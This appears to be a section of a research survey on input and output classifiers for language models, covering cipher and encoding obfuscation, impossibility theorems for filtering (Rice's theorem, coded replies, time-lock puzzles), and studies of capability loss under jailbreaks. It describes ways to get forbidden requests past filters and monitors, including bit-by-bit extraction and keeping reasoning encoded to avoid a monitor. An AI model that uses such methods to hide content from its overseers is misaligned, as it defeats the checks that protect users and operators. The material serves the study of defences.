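A person who approves the large picture has the same problem as a text classifier that checks a different version of the text than the target model receives. The simplest protection is to inspect the exact picture the model will receive.

Attackers can also try to exhaust a text normaliser's computing resources. Nested Base64 is fairly safe because each decoding shortens the text by a quarter, so for a message of *L* characters the total amount of text to process is at most *L*(1 + ¾ + (¾)² + …) = 4*L*. The work grows much faster if the normaliser can't identify the encoding and tries every decoder at each layer. With five decoders and six layers, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences to try. Compressed formats are also a risk because a short input can unpack into an enormous one.

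Even character folding can lengthen text. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that NFC never makes a string more than three times as long, which helps programmers reserve enough memory. The guarantee doesn't extend to NFKC, which expands one Arabic ligature into 18 characters.

For any request that needs a lot of computation, Schwarz recommends hard limits on processing time, memory and the number of steps. He didn't test these limits, but they are common in other software. DecipherGuard has a very strict limit of one decoding per message, so it doesn't read anything under a second layer of encoding.

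An operator also has to decide what happens when a message reaches the limit. If the system lets the message through, an attacker can hide a request behind more layers than the normaliser will process. If the system blocks it, it will also reject some harmless puzzles and technical questions. Blocking is probably the better choice for deep nesting, because few people have an innocent reason to encode a message six times. If a long document just takes too long to process, the operator could ask the user to send it in smaller parts.

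## Can a fixed set of decoders ever be complete?

A set of normalisation steps is complete if it can undo every obfuscation that the target model or the user can. No fixed list of decoders meets that standard for a chatbot that accepts any text and follows new instructions. A fixed list can be complete for a service that accepts only a narrow range of messages, but such a service gives up much of what makes a language model useful.

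### What completeness requires

The normaliser *N* is complete if *C(N(t(x)))* is "not allowed" for every request *x* that the classifier *C* labels "not allowed" in plain form and every obfuscation *t* from which the target model *M* can recover *x*. Equivalently, *S(N)*, the set of obfuscations that meet both the passing and the recovery conditions, is empty for every forbidden request. For encoded replies, the user takes the place of *M*, and because users have computers, any code that software can undo counts.

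This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. A normaliser that turned every message into "hello" would be complete with the toy classifier, which would then block everything. Completeness is therefore useful only if *C(N(z))* still equals *C(z)* for an ordinary message *z*.

Even after a thousand blocked messages, one that gets through would show that the set of decoders is incomplete. An operator can, however, check a narrower claim exhaustively. If *N* is supposed to undo any chain of one or two encodings from a list of five, there are 5 + 25 = 30 chains. A program can apply each chain to a large sample of harmless sentences and check whether *N* recovers them. A perfect score would show that *N* handles those 30 chains on similar text, but not whether it handles a sixth encoding.

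Completeness also depends on the target model. Suppose *N* has a decoder for everything the current model can undo. If the operator switches to a model that can undo a harder cipher, *N* becomes incomplete even though nobody has changed it. Giving the existing model a tool for running code can have the same effect, as Graves found with hidden instructions.

Decoders leave plain rewordings unchanged, so a set of decoders can be complete only if the classifier that reads their output catches every plain wording of a harmful request that the target model can interpret. All 15 classifiers that Bassani and Sanchez tested missed some veiled requests. Decoders would have other problems even if the classifier never misjudged plain text.

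### Counting the encodings

Suppose a normaliser has 20 decoders and must handle nested encodings. If it can't identify which encoding comes first, it has to try every chain of decoders. For up to three layers, that means 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420 decodings per message. A fourth layer adds 160,000, for a total of 168,420. If each decoding took 0.2 milliseconds, as DecipherGuard's Base64 step does, three layers would take about 1.7 seconds and four would take about 34.

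If the normaliser misclassifies noise as language once in 10,000 decodings, 168,420 decodings of a single message will produce about 17 false readings, each of which could cause a false alarm.

A well-designed program would do less work than this. A Base64 decoder can reject any text that contains a character outside its alphabet, which rules out many chains at once. Other chains are redundant. For example, a Caesar shift of three followed by a shift of five is the same as a shift of eight. But ciphers that replace letters with other letters are hard to rule out early, because almost any text is valid input for them.

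Some families of ciphers have too many members for anyone to write a decoder for each one. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter according to a scrambled alphabet, and there are 26! such alphabets, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Yet a single program can solve most long messages in any of them by frequency analysis. It starts with a trial alphabet in which the most common symbol stands for "e", then adjusts the alphabet until the decoded text has the letter patterns of English. The size of a family therefore doesn't show how hard it is to cover.

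Frequency analysis needs enough text, though. Picking out one of 26! alphabets takes about 88 bits of information. By a method Claude Shannon published in 1949, each letter of English text supplies roughly 3.2 bits, so a message needs about 28 letters before one reading clearly stands out. "Hello" has only five letters, of which only the third and fourth match. "Happy", "jelly" and "sunny" have the same pattern, so no solver could tell from the encoded word alone which of them the writer meant. A target model could tell if the message also explained the alphabet. The normaliser would then have to find that explanation, however the attacker worded it, and apply it correctly, which is much harder than reversing a known encoding.

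The total number of possible codes is larger still, but attackers could use only a tiny fraction of them. There are 11,881,376 strings of five letters, and the number of ways to pair each one with a five-letter code string has about 79 million digits, compared with 27 digits for 26!. Nearly all of these codes have no description much shorter than a complete table of 11.9 million entries, so an attacker couldn't fit one into a message. An operator only has to worry about rules short enough to state and simple enough for the model to follow. There are still too many of those to list, but one program might cover them all if it could interpret instructions as well as the target model does. Several theoretical papers bear on whether such a program could always succeed.

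### Programs and Rice's theorem

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) and its revised conference version, *Position* (2024), draw on a result about computer programs that Henry Rice published in 1953. The papers use "censorship" for any mechanism outside the language model that blocks or replaces text, including safety classifiers. "Semantic" censorship judges a text by its content, while "syntactic" censorship judges it by its form, such as whether it contains a listed word.

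Rice's theorem concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. It states that if some programs have a particular behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints "hello". For any program *Q*, one could write a new program that runs *Q* with its output hidden, then prints "hello" if *Q* finishes. The new program prints "hello" exactly when *Q* finishes, so the checker could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

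A message to a language model can contain a program, or instructions that amount to one, such as directions to decode one part of the message and use the result on another. An input classifier that had to predict the outcome of every possible set of instructions would face the undecidability problem in Rice's theorem. Royal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about packed malware.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because messages have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory. They also note that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the cases that no algorithm can decide. There is further reason for caution, because a chatbot always stops after some maximum number of tokens, so an operator can find out whether its reply to a message will contain "hello" by running the model. The theorem gives good reason to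 doubt that a method using less computation could predict the reply to every message. An output classifier doesn't have to predict the reply, but it has difficulty when the reply is in code.

### The theorem about coded replies

The second argument by Glukhov and colleagues deals with coded replies. They consider a transformation *g* that turns each string into a different string in such a way that an inverse, *g*⁻¹, recovers the original. Any substitution cipher is an example. The argument has two premises:

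- If a reply is forbidden, its transformed version *g*(reply) is also forbidden whenever the user knows *g*⁻¹.
- The model can apply any transformation that the user describes to its replies, up to some maximum length.

They conclude that a classifier which checks only the reply must permit either every string or none. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that some strings are permitted and others are forbidden.
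2. Choose a group of permitted strings and an equally large group of forbidden ones. One string in each group is enough, for example "green" (permitted) and "hello" (forbidden).
3. Because the groups are the same size, some invertible *g* turns the forbidden group into the permitted one. In the example, *g* swaps "hello" and "green" and leaves all other strings alone.
4. Now suppose that the model replies "green". By the second premise, it may have started with "hello" and applied *g*.
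5. The user may know *g*⁻¹. By the first premise, "green" is then forbidden.
6. But "green" was permitted in step 2. This is a contradiction, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The same reasoning works for every other permitted string. Unlike Rice's theorem, it applies to replies of limited length. More decoders wouldn't help, because the user might know an inverse that isn't on the operator's list.

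How much this matters depends first on what the user knows. Someone who receives "green" without having agreed on a code learns only the name of a colour. Step 5 of the proof concludes that the classifier must treat the reply as forbidden because the user *may* know the inverse. That follows only if the operator tolerates no risk. Most operators would let "green" through if the chance that it stood for something else were one in a billion. So the theorem shows that a classifier can't be certain based on the reply alone, but it doesn't show how often a good classifier will be wrong.

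A more serious weakness is that the proof allows a transformation tailored to one particular reply. In the example, *g* is the rule that "green" stands for "hello", so anyone who knows *g*⁻¹ already has the word "hello" and learns little from the model. To turn a forbidden answer of 1,000 words into one particular harmless essay, the user would need a key that effectively contained the answer. Glukhov and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that attackers usually don't know in advance which replies the system permits and so would use a transformation that doesn't depend on them.

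General-purpose ciphers avoid that weakness. A user can specify a Caesar shift in less than five bits, and the shift works on any text, so the content is in the reply. A modern cipher with a short key has the same advantage, and no decoder can reverse it without the key. Glukhov and colleagues outline how a user and a model could establish such a key through standard cryptography. But the encrypted reply would look like noise. A classifier couldn't read it but could detect it, as Broken-Token detects encoded prompts, and the operator could block it, though this would also affect users with a legitimate need for encoded text. The hardest replies to catch would read like ordinary prose but carry hidden content that a short, general key reveals. The swap in the proof doesn't show how to produce them.

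The theorem also doesn't cover an exchange classifier, which considers the request together with the reply. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result fails for methods of this kind, and that they haven't proved a similar result for inputs. If a user has to explain the code in the conversation, a classifier can block the explanation even when it can't decode the reply. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to do this. According to Glukhov and colleagues, such methods still face the problem of undecidable programs and can miss a forbidden task split into innocent-looking parts.

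They also consider the strictest output rule that leaves a model any use, which permits only two replies. Each reply conveys one bit, so in principle a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time over many conversations. "Hello" takes 40 bits at eight bits per letter, and an answer of 6,000 characters would take 48,000. In every conversation, the model would have to compose the same hidden answer and the input classifier would have to miss the instructions. An output rule therefore can't guarantee that a forbidden text won't get out, though anyone is unlikely to get a long answer this way.

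### Which policies a classifier can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, preprint, November 2026) distinguishes rules that a program can enforce perfectly from rules that it can't. It defines a policy as a set *B* of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The main theorem applies to a model that can produce any finite string when given the right prompt. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a string belongs to *B*.

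If an algorithm can decide *B*, the operator can use it as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. They search through all prompts, and all the random choices the model could make, until they find a combination that produces *w*. The search must end because the model can produce every string. They then give the guard *w* with that prompt, and the guard's label is the answer, so this procedure is an algorithm for deciding *B*.

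When *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a list of corrections would make it exact, and no exact guard exists. Adding any finite number of decoders therefore can't make a guard exact either. A guard that never passes a forbidden output must then block infinitely many permitted ones.

| What the policy forbids | Does an exact guard exist? |
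|---|---|
| Any output that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| The same, if every program stops within a number of steps that one can calculate from its text | Yes, by running the program |
| Messages that lead to harm when the recipient can carry out any program exactly | No |
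| Anything, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes, in principle |

The toy rule against the word "hello" belongs in the first row. Whether a guard can enforce a stricter rule, against any text from which a reader can recover "hello", depends on the reader. No guard could enforce it if the reader could carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. If the reader is a target model that always stops, running the model on the text would show whether it recovers "hello".

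Amer and colleagues reconcile the last row with the theorem about coded replies, which also concerns outputs of limited length, by explaining that the two results use different kinds of policy. Their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas in the earlier theorem, whether a string is forbidden depends on what the recipient knows how to decode.

Real chatbots belong in the last row because they limit the length of their replies. They have only finitely many possible outputs, so a complete table of labels would be an exact guard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens, however, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. A much shorter program might give the same labels, but the theorem doesn't provide one. Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can construct the exact guard for every length limit if the underlying policy is undecidable, but they add that this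 doesn't prove that the guard for one particular system is unavailable or computationally demanding.

They also stress that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error. It counts strings, most of which will never appear in a conversation. For any given pattern of use, some finite set of strings covers, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. Even if the policy is undecidable, a guard that passed only the permitted strings in that set would never pass a forbidden output, and would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time.

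A low average error is less reassuring when attackers choose the inputs. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit of *ασλ* on the expected loss per use, where *α* is the share of uses that come from attackers, *σ* is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* is the smallest loss that this causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of these attacks succeed, a service with a million uses a day would have 50 successful attacks daily, even if the guard almost never made a mistake with anyone else.

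The preprint is a first version, but readers can check the central proof, which takes only a few lines and relies on textbook results. Amer and colleagues say that several of their results are close to known ones. The preprint is useful for the question of completeness because it shows which assumptions an impossibility claim needs. Anyone who claims that no filter can ever work has to specify the policy, the possible outputs and what counts as working.

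### Filters that are much faster than the model

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect filtering can be impossible simply because the classifier has less computing power than the target model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

The best-known puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its creator multiplies two prime numbers to get *n*, and publishes *n* and a starting number *r*. To solve it, someone squares *r* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, then does the same to that remainder, for *t* squarings in all. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut.

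Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and let *r* be 2 and *t* be 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the same answer directly from 2⁴ = 16. The solver soon notices a repeating pattern with numbers this small, but nobody knows a general shortcut that works without the primes when they are hundreds of digits long and *t* is in the billions.

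Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a forbidden request in a prompt that reads like any other harmless prompt. They assume that harmless prompts vary a lot and that a known random process can imitate them. For example, if a writer tosses a coin to choose between "big" and "large", a reader who knows the procedure can tell from the word how the coin landed. Instead of making such choices at random, the attacker uses a random-looking string to determine them. The string contains a puzzle and an encrypted request, and the puzzle's solution is the decryption key.

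The target model in the proof is built to find such requests. It reconstructs the random choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it behaves like an ordinary model. A filter that is much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. If it lets the harmless prompts through, it will also let through nearly all the prompts that hide requests. No decoder can help, because the prompt shows no sign of containing anything to decode.

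The result depends on several conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist. Cryptographers believe that they do, but nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer would break the version with repeated squaring, and researchers have proposed others that it might not break.
- The filter must be much faster than the model. The gap in the theorem is typically between *t* steps and *t* raised to some power below one. If that power were ½ and *t* were 10¹², the filter would be limited to about a million steps. This leaves some doubt about a classifier that is, say, only ten times cheaper than the model.
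- The target model must have the special mode. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but it doesn't show that any company's model works like this.

An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the behaviour of its model may be contrived. It responds that apparently artificial weaknesses have turned into real attacks before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. That example is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it isn't evidence that ordinary language models have the mode in question. The earlier version also includes variants that defeat even filters slower than the model, but these require the model to cooperate by sharing a secret key with the attacker or publishing a public key.

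The second condition fits current practice reasonably well. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and that leading target models are much larger. An operator could use a classifier as powerful as the target model. In the earlier version, Ball and colleagues object that the operator might then as well replace the model with the classifier, and would also have to make sure the classifier was safe. The first objection seems hasty, because an operator might accept double the cost to have one copy of a model check another.

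Ball and colleagues also show that a filter can fail even if it may edit a prompt before passing it on, as a normaliser does when the target model receives its output. Their proof relies on watermarking, a way of hiding a signal in text so that it survives editing. The hidden request gets through if it survives every edit the filter is allowed to make. But no known watermark survives all possible edits, so the result doesn't rule out a normaliser that works by rewriting the prompt completely.

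Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's replies, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies when recognising the harm requires a longer computation than the filter can carry out. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not cover a plainly worded answer to a forbidden question.

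This doesn't rule out using the target model's internals. The filter in the proof receives the prompt but has no access to the model's weights when it runs, and it fails because it lacks the computing resources to solve the puzzle. Once the model has solved the puzzle, the decrypted request exists somewhere in its calculations, and a monitor inside the model, such as an internal probe, might find it there without repeating the work. The theorem doesn't show that this would succeed, only that the monitor would avoid the obstacle it describes. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's architecture and weights, along with computing resources comparable to the model's own.

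### Services that accept only a fixed set of messages

Each of these results relies on the user being able to write anything, the model being able to follow any instructions, or the range of possible replies being enormous. An operator who restricts these freedoms enough can make a fixed set of decoders complete for that service.

Glukhov and colleagues describe doing this with "prompt templates", a collection of permitted messages that the designer writes in advance. The system accepts nothing else. Their example is an email assistant with templates for drafting a message, scheduling a meeting or finding emails about a topic. A language model can choose the template that best matches what the user typed, but the system passes on only the template. Because the collection is finite and fairly small, people can check every template before the service opens.

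Suppose a toll company's assistant accepts only 50 questions, ten of which include a date from the past 365 days in a fixed format. There are then 40 + 10 × 365 = 3,690 possible messages. The system rejects "aGVsbG8=", "khoor" and "hello" with a Cyrillic о because none of them is among those messages, so it needs no decoders. If the replies also come from a fixed list of 200, the company can approve each one in advance.

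The company should also fix which reply goes with which question. If a language model can still choose among the 200 replies according to a user's instructions, each choice conveys up to 7.6 bits, and the argument about extracting text bit by bit applies again. Glukhov and colleagues point out that if the same message always produces the same reply, the operator can replace the language model with a lookup table. Users can't give instructions to a table, so they can extract only the approved replies. Several harmless replies might still add up to something harmful, and checking combinations takes a lot of work because 200 replies already form eight million sequences of three.

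A single free-text field can undo the guarantee. If the company adds a comment box that accepts 20 letters, the box alone allows 26²⁰ different entries, or about 2 × 10²⁸. Glukhov and colleagues suggest storing such content separately, so that the system can act on the template without the language model reading that content. A simple program can also check that a date or number-plate field follows a strict format.

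Restricting the characters or vocabulary isn't enough, because users can set up a private code in ordinary words. A service that accepted only 2,000 common English words would reject Base64, look-alike letters and Zulu, but a user could still write, for example, that "seven" means a greeting.

Completeness leaves the service able to do very little. Glukhov and colleagues say that a lookup table would be far less useful than existing language models, and that the method blocks many perfectly safe messages. The toll assistant can't translate a letter, explain an unusual bill or handle a question its designers didn't expect. Amer and colleagues add that refusing more messages isn't automatically safer, since a refusal can withhold a warning or a remedy. For example, a driver who has broken down in a toll lane may need an answer that isn't on the list.

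An operator worried mainly about what an assistant might do can restrict its actions without restricting its language. Amer and colleagues prove that a program which watches every action and can stop any of them in time can exactly enforce a list of forbidden actions. If the toll company forbids its assistant to issue refunds above $50, the monitor can block a larger refund however the customer disguised the request, because it checks the refund itself, which is not encoded. A chatbot that only answers questions has only one kind of action, delivering text, so the monitor would have to decide whether the text was harmful before letting it through.

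## What does an obfuscation cost the attacker, and is that cost falling?

An attacker can get an obfuscated request past the classifier and still receive a poor answer. The target model has to decode the request while working on the question, and often has to encode its reply too. This extra work lowers the quality of the answer, an effect called capability loss or the jailbreak tax. Recent measurements suggest that the loss is shrinking for single questions as models get stronger.

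### Why working in code makes answers worse

Suppose someone asks for 17 × 24 in a Caesar cipher, with the numbers written as words. If the model decodes "seventeen" as "seventy", its answer will be wrong even if its arithmetic is perfect. Writing the working in cipher also adds a chance of error at every step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time in plain language, it completes 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. If the cipher lowers its accuracy to 95% per step, that falls to about 36%.

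Encoding can also make a text much longer. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* that one simple cipher multiplied the number of tokens by almost eight. All five models they tested failed to decode it, and the researchers attribute this to both the extra length and the cipher's rarity in training data.

Researchers measure capability loss by giving a model the same benchmark with and without the attack. In January 2026 Anthropic published a small test of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and let it reason before choosing an answer. It scored 74.2% without obfuscation, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Both attacks disguised the request and the reply.

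These questions have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because such a large difference between two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that lower the score less.

### The jailbreak tax

The loss is hard to measure on dangerous questions. Few people can judge whether a harmful answer is correct, and researchers outside the company usually have no version of the model that answers such questions freely, so they have no baseline. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

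They used 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions. They instructed some models to refuse the subject and trained others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing training and reworded the mathematics problems to mention forbidden subjects. To check that the rewording hadn't just made the problems harder, they wrote a second version about unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version.

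They then ran eight published attacks and compared the answers with those of the original model. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the accuracy under attack, counting only the questions that the model answers, the jailbreak tax is

(*B* − *J*) / *B*

By the same formula, Claude Opus 4 lost 56% and 34% under the two attacks in Anthropic's test.

The attacks reduced accuracy by anything from almost nothing to 92%. A 92% loss would take a model from solving 94% of the school problems to about 8%. Attacks that got answers equally often could differ greatly in how many of those answers were right. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku drew answers to over 99% of the questions, but reduced accuracy by up to 26%. One attack simply cancelled the instruction to refuse and caused no loss, so the refusals themselves hadn't damaged the model's abilities.

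Nikolić and colleagues also compared the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The larger models did not lose less capability than the smaller ones. If that held generally, operators could count on capability loss as a lasting protection.

### Stronger Claude models lost less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in a later study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 attacks on five Claude models. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Nineteen of the attacks used ciphers, and most of the 28 attacks came from experienced people who had been trying to defeat Anthropic's safeguards.

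Zhu and colleagues took harmless test questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, chosen to cover biological knowledge and scientific reasoning. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and counted the best result, because an attacker would also look for whichever worked best.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no attack | GPQA Diamond, average under attack | Average loss on five benchmarks |
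|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6 with thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The last column gives the share of the original score that the model lost. (Zhu and colleagues state the first and last of these figures, and the other four follow from their accuracy table.)

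Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 with thinking comes from one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning, where the model lost 24.5% of its normal score. It lost an average of 3.5% on the other four. Thinking had raised its normal score on the cloning questions from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised its score under attack only from 62.7% to 73.2%. A newly gained ability may be easier to disrupt than an old one, though one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

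Attackers care more about how good the answer is than about what percentage of its quality the attack removed. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 with thinking scored higher under attack than Opus 4.5 did when it wasn't attacked. Even if the percentage loss had stayed the same, attackers would have got better answers from each stronger model.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different kinds of damage. Zhu and colleagues applied every attack with a fixed template or encoding, so the original question was still recoverable. They checked transcripts from three models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. In the study by Nikolić and colleagues, the largest losses came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request, and only one of the eight attacks, translation, was an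 obfuscation in the sense used here. If rewriting removes a number from a problem, a stronger target model can't put it back. The cipher result therefore seems more relevant to decoders, but it comes from a single company's models and assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

### The loss from the attack that works

Averages over 28 attacks include many that the classifier would block. Zhu and colleagues tested this by applying each attack to 25 harmful requests and running Anthropic's deployed classifier on the resulting exchanges. Most attacks almost never got past it. Some complex ciphers did so between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the target model's ability by roughly a third. One automated attack got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced ability by less than 5%. The versions of it that evaded the classifier more often did not reduce ability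 any more than the others.

An attacker who has that last attack has no reason to accept the average loss of capability. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a developer's safety case (its documented argument that a system is safe enough to release) not rely on attacks making the model much less capable. This advice seems right for single questions. The exact pass rates are uncertain because they come from only 25 requests, but a much lower rate would still be enough for an attacker who can try again.

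A smaller loss in answer quality can change the attacker's decision. Suppose a full-quality answer is worth 6 hours of work, an obfuscation takes 3 hours, and the answer loses value in proportion to the drop in benchmark score. If the score drops by 56%, the answer is worth about 2.6 hours and the attack isn't worthwhile. If it drops by only 7.7%, the answer is worth about 5.5 hours, so the attack becomes worthwhile even though nobody has discovered a new obfuscation or removed a decoder.

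### Reasoning in ciphered text

Long tasks may still be much harder to carry out in coded text. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, attacks tended to lower models' scores more on benchmarks where reasoning mattered more. Letting a model reason before answering raised its normal score by about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, but by only 1 point on a benchmark that mainly tests recall. Across all the models, the average loss under attack was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the recall benchmark. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

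They also cite *All Code, No Thought*, in which Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A model that can think in plain language avoids most of this difficulty by decoding the question once, working on it normally and encoding only the answer. This is probably part of why extended thinking reduced the losses so much. It also means an operator who can inspect the reasoning may find the request there in plain words.

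In a preliminary test on longer work, Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals, which searched the web and delegated parts of the work to copies of itself. When they encoded only the task, the model decoded it once and did everything else in plain text, where a monitor would have noticed it. They therefore instructed the model to stay in code throughout. Its average loss across nine attacks, five of them ciphers, was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions.

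The losses ranged from 1.7% for a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13 to 75.6% for an attack that used no cipher. The model also kept slipping back into plain text, and only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the cipher. A determined attacker might adapt the attacks better than Zhu and colleagues did, but their result suggests that an operator has more chances to catch obfuscation in a project than in a single question.

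### Stronger models can undo more obfuscations

A stronger model can also decode text that a weaker one could not. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains why this is a safety problem. Developers train a model on a very wide range of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests with a much narrower set of examples. The model may therefore learn to follow instructions in Base64 without learning to refuse harmful ones. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation.

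Wei and colleagues tested Base64 on 32 harmful requests. When both the request and the reply were encoded, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's results were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't follow the encoded text. GPT-4 had no unclear results and answered 34% of the requests, so the more capable model was more vulnerable. They predicted the same pattern for other encodings. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, but they thought GPT-5 might.

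A fixed set of decoders also covers a smaller share of encodings as models learn to undo more of them. Suppose an operator has decoders for 20 encodings, and the target model can undo those and 5 others. The decoders cover 80% of what the model can undo. If the next model can undo 50, they cover 40%, even if attackers have learned nothing new. These numbers are invented, and the share of encodings covered isn't the share of attacks caught, because an attacker needs only the gap that is easiest to use. But when coverage is lower, someone who tries encodings at random will find a gap sooner.

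Later tests support the premise that decoding ability has grown. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 262 short texts encrypted with nine ciphers, giving them three worked examples of each cipher. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original text exactly. GPT-4o mini recovered 1% of the texts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 9%, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45%. On the cipher that had been difficult for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 83% of the time. The four models scored here date from 2024, and results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer ones do considerably better.

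How far this growth extends is less certain. Maskey and colleagues tested five models of the same generation on nine ciphers and concluded that models decode only ciphers common in their training data. But *CipherBank* included ciphers that Li and colleagues designed themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 58% of the texts in one of these, while GPT-4o recovered 1%. Given examples, a capable model can evidently work out some rules that were probably not in its training data. Decrypting text protected by modern encryption still requires the key, and the models Maskey and colleagues tested recovered almost nothing from such text.

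### Can classifiers keep up?

The obvious reply to the capability-gap argument is that classifiers are built from language models, so a classifier built from next year's model should improve as well. Target models may also be better at refusing harmful requests in coded text than they were in 2023. When Maskey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet just to decipher text in a Caesar cipher, it reproduced 99% of the harmless texts exactly but only 64% of the harmful instructions. The researchers attribute such drops to the model's safety training.

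The important factor is therefore the gap in capability between the classifier and the target model. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter can't flag text it can't decode. Anthropic built its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 from its smaller Haiku models, so the scores of Haiku 4.5 give a rough idea of the gap. On ordinary text from GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 scored 28 percentage points below Opus 4.6 with thinking. When the attack obfuscated the text, it scored 48 points below.

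Wei and colleagues' claim is too strong, however. A classifier can flag coded text without decoding it, although this causes more false alarms. Such flagging may be why most of the 28 attacks failed against Anthropic's deployed classifier.

A larger classifier isn't necessarily harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes and attacked them by adding optimised strings of tokens to the text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, some models did worse against the attack than models a fiftieth of their size.

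Training on examples of the attacks helped, and larger models needed fewer examples. But at every size tested, if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained. That advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think sufficiently large classifiers might eventually reverse it. They didn't test ciphers, so their results apply only indirectly to decoding.

Cost is the main obstacle to closing the gap. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the target could double the cost of the service. An operator that spends a fixed share of its computation on classification can enlarge the classifier as the target model grows. Upgrading the target model but keeping the old classifier, or cutting the classifier's budget, widens the gap.

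An internal probe, a very small classifier that works from the target model's internal calculations, avoids part of this problem because the model has already decoded the text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that performed about as well as far larger language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But they report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

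## How should a classifier be tested against attackers who adapt?

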